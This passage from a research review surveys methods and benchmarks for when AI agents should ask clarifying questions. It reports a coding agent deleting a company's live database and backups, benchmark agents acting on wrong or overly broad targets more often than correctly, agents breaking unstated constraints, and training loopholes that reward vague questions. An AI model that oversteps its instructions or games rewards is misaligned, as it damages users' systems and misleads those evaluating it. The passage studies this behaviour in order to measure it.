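
Information gain can also be a poor guide during training. Huang and colleagues used an estimate of it to choose which questions the agent would practise. The agent then scored 23.3 on airline tasks, compared with 26.7 when nothing guided the choice and 35.0 with CLEAT's own estimates. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

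Training can also reward vague questions when the simulated user is too helpful. If "Can you tell me more?" makes the simulator reveal the whole goal, training does not encourage more specific questions. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulator that gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

A reward for answerability has a similar loophole, because users can most easily answer questions they have already answered. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore check for redundancy first. But leaving answerability out of the reward was worse. The model then asked 2.5 questions per task, and the agent solved 24.4% of tasks, hardly more than with no questions.

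### Training in advance or calculating during the conversation

Training requires a lot of computation at first but little for each later decision. CIGAsk's main training run took about 22 hours on eight H100 processors, or about 0.6 seconds of one processor's time per conversation if spread over a million conversations. CLEAT's training allows for up to 10,000 simulated continuations, but its controller needs none after training. Calculating during the conversation, as REVOIR does, takes several times as many tokens as letting the model decide. If an assistant has few users or its tasks constantly change, this may still require less computation overall than training.

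Calculation is also easier to adapt when the cost of a question changes, because the designer only has to change one number. Among the trained systems, only Berant and colleagues' assistant takes the cost as an input. A designer would have to change the rewards for CIGAsk and the software model and retrain both. With CLEAT, a designer could raise the controller's threshold from zero to the new cost, but the agent would still ask questions of its own as if the cost hadn't changed.

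Training doesn't guarantee better decisions either, as the best version of REVOIR beat a trained policy in the household test.

Both approaches rely on simulated users, but the simulator's faults are harder to remove after training. If a calculation assumes that users always answer clearly, the designer can edit the instructions for simulating replies. A trained model has already adapted its behavior to the simulator. When Li and colleagues repeated their training with a weaker model playing the user, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.677. They checked eight of this simulator's replies, and only one matched the intent it was supposed to express. In one case, the assistant asked which expense the user meant, and the simulator named research and development instead of selling and administrative expenses.

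CLEAT would be hard to run with real people instead of a simulator, because it has to replay the same conversation with and without a question, and a real user can't forget having answered. Developers could compare similar users instead, but differences between them would add noise to estimates that are already noisy.

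## Testing whether agents ask when they should

An assistant that asks questions at the right moments and one that asks at random can ask equally often, so frequency, the easiest thing to measure, isn't enough to distinguish them. A tester also has to know which requests were unclear, what the answers changed, and how much harm the wrong guesses did.

### Why the rate of asking misleads

Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests to tell Sam that a meeting has moved. In 80 cases the address book holds only one Sam, so the request is clear. In the other 20 it holds two, and the assistant's best guess is right 80% of the time. As before, reaching the right Sam is worth 10, messaging the wrong one loses 20, and a question costs 1. The best policy is to ask in the 20 unclear cases and act in the rest. This table shows how much value five assistants lose compared with that policy:

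| Assistant | Asks when unclear | Asks when clear | Asks overall | Wrong messages | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only when the request is unclear | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Asks at random | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.2 | 96 |
| Asks only when unclear, but too vaguely to learn anything | 100% | 0% | 20% | 4 | 120 |
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80 |
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 100 |

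Three of these assistants ask 20% of the time, but one loses nothing and another does worse than an assistant that never asks. A sound test therefore includes both clear and unclear requests and reports how often the assistant asks for each. It also checks whether the user's answer changed the result, since only that check identifies the assistant that asks vague questions. Finally, it records the harm done by wrong guesses, so that the tester can calculate each assistant's total loss relative to the best policy.

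That sum depends on the cost of a question, so the tester has to state that cost. If a question costs 5 instead of 1, always asking loses 400 and never asking loses only 20.

Researchers who train models to ask have encountered several of these assistants in practice. Li and colleagues, who developed CIGAsk, found that their models, when only prompted, either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with other methods on a set of vague and complete instructions. CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the vague ones, but some methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they correctly chose between asking and answering.

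### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

A model that doesn't ask a clarifying question may have failed to detect the ambiguity, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) distinguished these cases in *Knowing but Not Showing* by testing ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

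When judging whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When responding to the same questions, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

Most of the models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so the first figure overstates their ability to detect ambiguity. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones without identifying what is unclear about them. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions.

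Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. This raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even less often. A passage about the 1982 film makes the question about Annie easier to answer, but it isn't evidence that the user meant that film. An assistant with a search tool could make the same mistake more often, since it will usually find something that looks like an answer.

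Answering first can still be better than asking if the user can easily correct a mistake, as the Santa example showed. The user is more likely to notice the mistake if the assistant says which film it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, accounts for this by separating agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing the gap. Su and Cardie's categories don't separate out stated assumptions, so their results may make some careful answers look careless.

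The ten models are now old, with the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations. But the more recent GPT-5.4 mini also asked very few questions in REVOIR's tests when it reasoned at length.

### Guessing when mistakes do damage

A coding agent that guesses wrong can do more harm than an assistant that gives a wrong answer about a film. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported incident at a company called PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent's instruction had not confined it to the test environment.

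Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of infrastructure task, such as deleting old code branches or undoing a software release. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which makes 2,208 in all. The versions vary in three ways:

- how clearly the user states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely the user identifies the target, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" (four levels)
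- whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system (two levels)

The environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent did only what the user intended, changed the wrong thing or did more than intended. The agents ran commands without asking permission for each one, but they could still stop and ask a question.

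Ji and colleagues tested three models in three agent programs, or harnesses, which give a model its tools and carry out its commands.

| Program and model | Did only the right thing | Wrong target or too broad | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
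| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Every combination overstepped more often than it succeeded. Among the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8–67.8% went wrong in one of these ways.

DeepSeek-v4 has the most successes but also does the most damage. Suppose a success scores 1, overstepping scores −L, and a run without any action scores 0. DeepSeek-v4 then scores higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code only if L is below 0.8. For a deleted database, L would be far higher. This comparison gives no credit for Haiku's questions, because nobody answered them.

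Agents' performance fell most when the target was unclear. When the instruction named a unique target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. When the description of the target was vaguest, this fell to 8.6%. At that success rate, acting is worthwhile only if overstepping loses less than a tenth of what a success gains. Yet agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest descriptions, compared with 70.9% when the instruction named a unique target.

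The damage a mistake could do had hardly any effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked 42.0% of the time when a mistake would stay contained and 47.1% when it would spread. The rule for asking depends on both the chance of a wrong guess and the loss it would cause, but these agents responded somewhat to the chance and barely to the loss.

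Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that finds three old branches can ask which one the user means, whereas danger by itself doesn't point to a missing fact. The agents could still have asked for confirmation when an action was dangerous, but they seldom did. A second possible reason is that only the wording of the instruction changed, so an agent that inspected the system may have found no sign of greater danger.

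The agent program also affects how often a model asks when it is unsure. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after writing a plan or doing a trial run, so the user would have had to work out that it needed help. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user.

### Estimating what the answers would have changed

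UnderSpecBench treats a run as over once the agent asks a question, so it can't show whether the answer would have helped. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates this without simulating a user. It includes seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version has complete instructions. The other six make the goal, the context (details such as which data source to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do) either ambiguous or missing.

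Five models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the agents' questions. To estimate the value of a reply, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and program on the complete instructions. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the success lost to poor instructions the agents would have recovered with replies.

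| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered | Lost success recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
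| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

Agents asked most usefully when the goal was missing, because they couldn't get far without one. When a constraint was missing, they finished tasks as often as with complete instructions, but they broke rules that nobody had told them about. This shows that an agent's progress is a poor signal of whether it needs to ask, and a user who checks only whether the agent finishes would miss the broken rules. It is harsh to blame an agent for breaking an unstated rule, and a person might have broken some of them too.

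The estimates probably overstate how much the agents' questions would have helped, because they assume the user replied to any question with the complete instructions. An agent that asked about a file format would also get credit for learning the goal.

Even so, the estimates change which agent program looks best. NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5–10.7% for the other three programs. Codex led NullClaw by 2.3 percentage points in the observed results, but NullClaw would have led by an estimated 6.4 points if the questions had been answered. A test that leaves questions unanswered can therefore favour agents that guess. But this comparison leaves out the runs with complete instructions, where needless questions would have counted against NullClaw.

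Results also varied widely between attempts. In Codex, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1% of the incomplete versions, but all three times on only 9.7%. Running each task once can give an average success rate, but it is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a particular request.

### Asking enough questions, and the right ones

When several details are missing, an agent also has to know what to ask about and when it has learned enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of these problems, the researchers can work out exactly which facts the model needs.

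Suppose a model is told that an animal can swim and must decide whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. The question about gills is enough to identify a shark, but the model needs all three answers to identify a penguin. The benchmark classifies this as a problem with three missing facts because three answers are enough to identify any of the four animals.

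The main measure is final sufficiency, which records whether the model gathered enough information to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave. Accuracy alone can hide poor questioning, because a model may guess the answer without needing to ask. In an earlier medical test, a model with 30 billion parameters answered 60–70% of cases correctly before asking anything.

The models almost always detected that something was missing. In the logic problems, they described an incomplete problem as complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number over four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the exact set of facts it needed in more than 40% of these problems, and telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

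An agent that underestimates how much information is missing will stop asking too soon, like one that asks for the date of a London flight but not which airport. A poor first question did much less harm than stopping too soon. When models learned a needed fact from their second question but not their first, most gathered enough information nearly as often as when they had learned one from the first.

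The model must then use what it learns. Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished games of Twenty Questions and asked each to name the hidden object. The stronger models did so more reliably. So when an agent asks and still fails, it may have asked a good question but used the answer poorly.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) also measure the user's effort. They removed or blurred details in 750 programming problems to produce 2,250 unclear requests, and tested eleven coding agents. A script played the user and supplied each missing detail when the agent asked about it. In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the problems from the unclear requests and 89.0% after clarification.

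| Agent | Missing details recovered | Average turn in which it recovered them | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.5 | 0.722 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.9 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 64.0% | 1.6 | 0.456 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.4 | 0.365 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.6 | 0.279 |

The average turn is misleading by itself, because it leaves out details that the agent never recovered. CodeLlama-70B looks nearly as quick as GPT-5-Coder but missed most of what it needed. The combined score corrects for this. A detail counts fully if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third:

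value of a detail = 1 / log₂(turn + 1)

This discount is the same for every user and isn't based on any measured burden on them. The score also doesn't show whether an agent asks needless questions, because every request in the test was unclear.

GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about one detail and identified the next one it needed only after getting an answer. ClarEval gives higher scores for grouping questions, but in MT-InfoSeek's logic and biology problems, models often gathered more of the needed information when they spread the same number of questions over more turns.

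Both results make sense if the right approach depends on how the questions are related. A programmer can specify the data type without first choosing the sort order, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for one answer before asking the other question. In a diagnosis, one answer can determine what to ask next. For example, the choice of examination depends on whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic. In MT-InfoSeek's medical problems, models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they learned every necessary fact.

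### How often an agent asks in ordinary use

Benchmarks use requests that researchers wrote or altered, but companies can also observe how agents handle real ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its questions increased faster than users' interruptions, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

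A separate sample covered 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
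| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify an unclear request, though asking the user to choose between approaches can also reveal what they want. Many of the other stops serve a different purpose, such as getting a password, which the agent has to ask for because it can't guess it. The most common reason users interrupted suggests that Claude Code sometimes carried on without information the user had. But users also interrupted to correct mistakes that a question might not have prevented.

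Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks have more steps, so an agent that asked at random points would also ask more often during them. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Claude classified the sessions, and the data come from one product in late 2025 and early 2026.

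Experienced Claude Code users seem to prefer stepping in when something goes wrong to approving every action in advance. The most experienced users let it run without approving its actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This approach is sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API are irreversible.

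A company could learn more by having the agent record its best guess before each question. If the user's answer matched the guess 99 times in 100, and each question took a minute of the user's time, the questions would be worthwhile only if a mistake wasted more than 100 minutes. This record wouldn't include the times the agent should have asked but didn't. The company could find some of those, but not all, by looking at actions that users corrected or undid.

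### What simulated users leave out

In most tests where the assistant gets replies to its questions, a script or a language model plays the user. This simulated user reads every question, answers promptly and never gives up. Suppose again that the assistant is 80% sure which Sam the user means, but that a message to the wrong Sam does no further harm. Acting is worth 8 and asking is worth 9. If one user in five abandons the task when the assistant asks, asking is worth only 7. A test with a simulated user that never gives up would therefore score asking higher, even though real users would be better off if the assistant guessed.

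Users who must keep approving actions also stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of approval requests. This doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the actions may well have been harmless. But, as in the off-switch game, a veto is worth less when the user isn't paying attention. A test whose simulated user reviews the fiftieth request as carefully as the first will therefore overestimate the value of asking for approval.

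Simulated answers are often too clear as well. MT-InfoSeek leaves ambiguous, changing and inconsistent replies to future work, and it treats every question as equally burdensome. Li and colleagues had two experts rate how natural 50 of ClarEval's requests sounded. The requests averaged 4.12 out of 5, close to the 4.25 for real questions from a programming website. Li and colleagues didn't compare the scripted answers with real ones, so the answers may be less realistic than the requests.

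Users also can't give a clear answer about something they haven't thought of. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to make it retry the payment. But the shop's records show that most payments that timed out had gone through, so retrying would charge customers twice. Asking the owner "Is there anything else I should know?" wouldn't help, because the owner doesn't know about the problem.

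Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each has five requirements, and the initial instruction covers at most two of them. The agent can discover the others in the project's files or by running experiments. It can also question a simulated user who doesn't know them all. After each failed attempt, the user sees a consequence, such as a double charge, and revises the instruction. This table shows how often four of the twelve models met all five requirements:

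| Model | Complete instructions | Partial instructions, first attempt | Partial instructions, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

In an audit of 100 failed runs, 72 failed because the agent misused evidence it already had. In 21, the agent had run a check that showed the problem but never fixed it. Making three of the models write a plan before starting didn't raise the share of tasks they completed on the first attempt.

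The tasks are designed so that the agent can discover every requirement without the user, which isn't true of real work. Liu and colleagues also examined 100 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred from the project 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The other 48% had to come from the user, and asking at the start would have recovered only those the user already had in mind.
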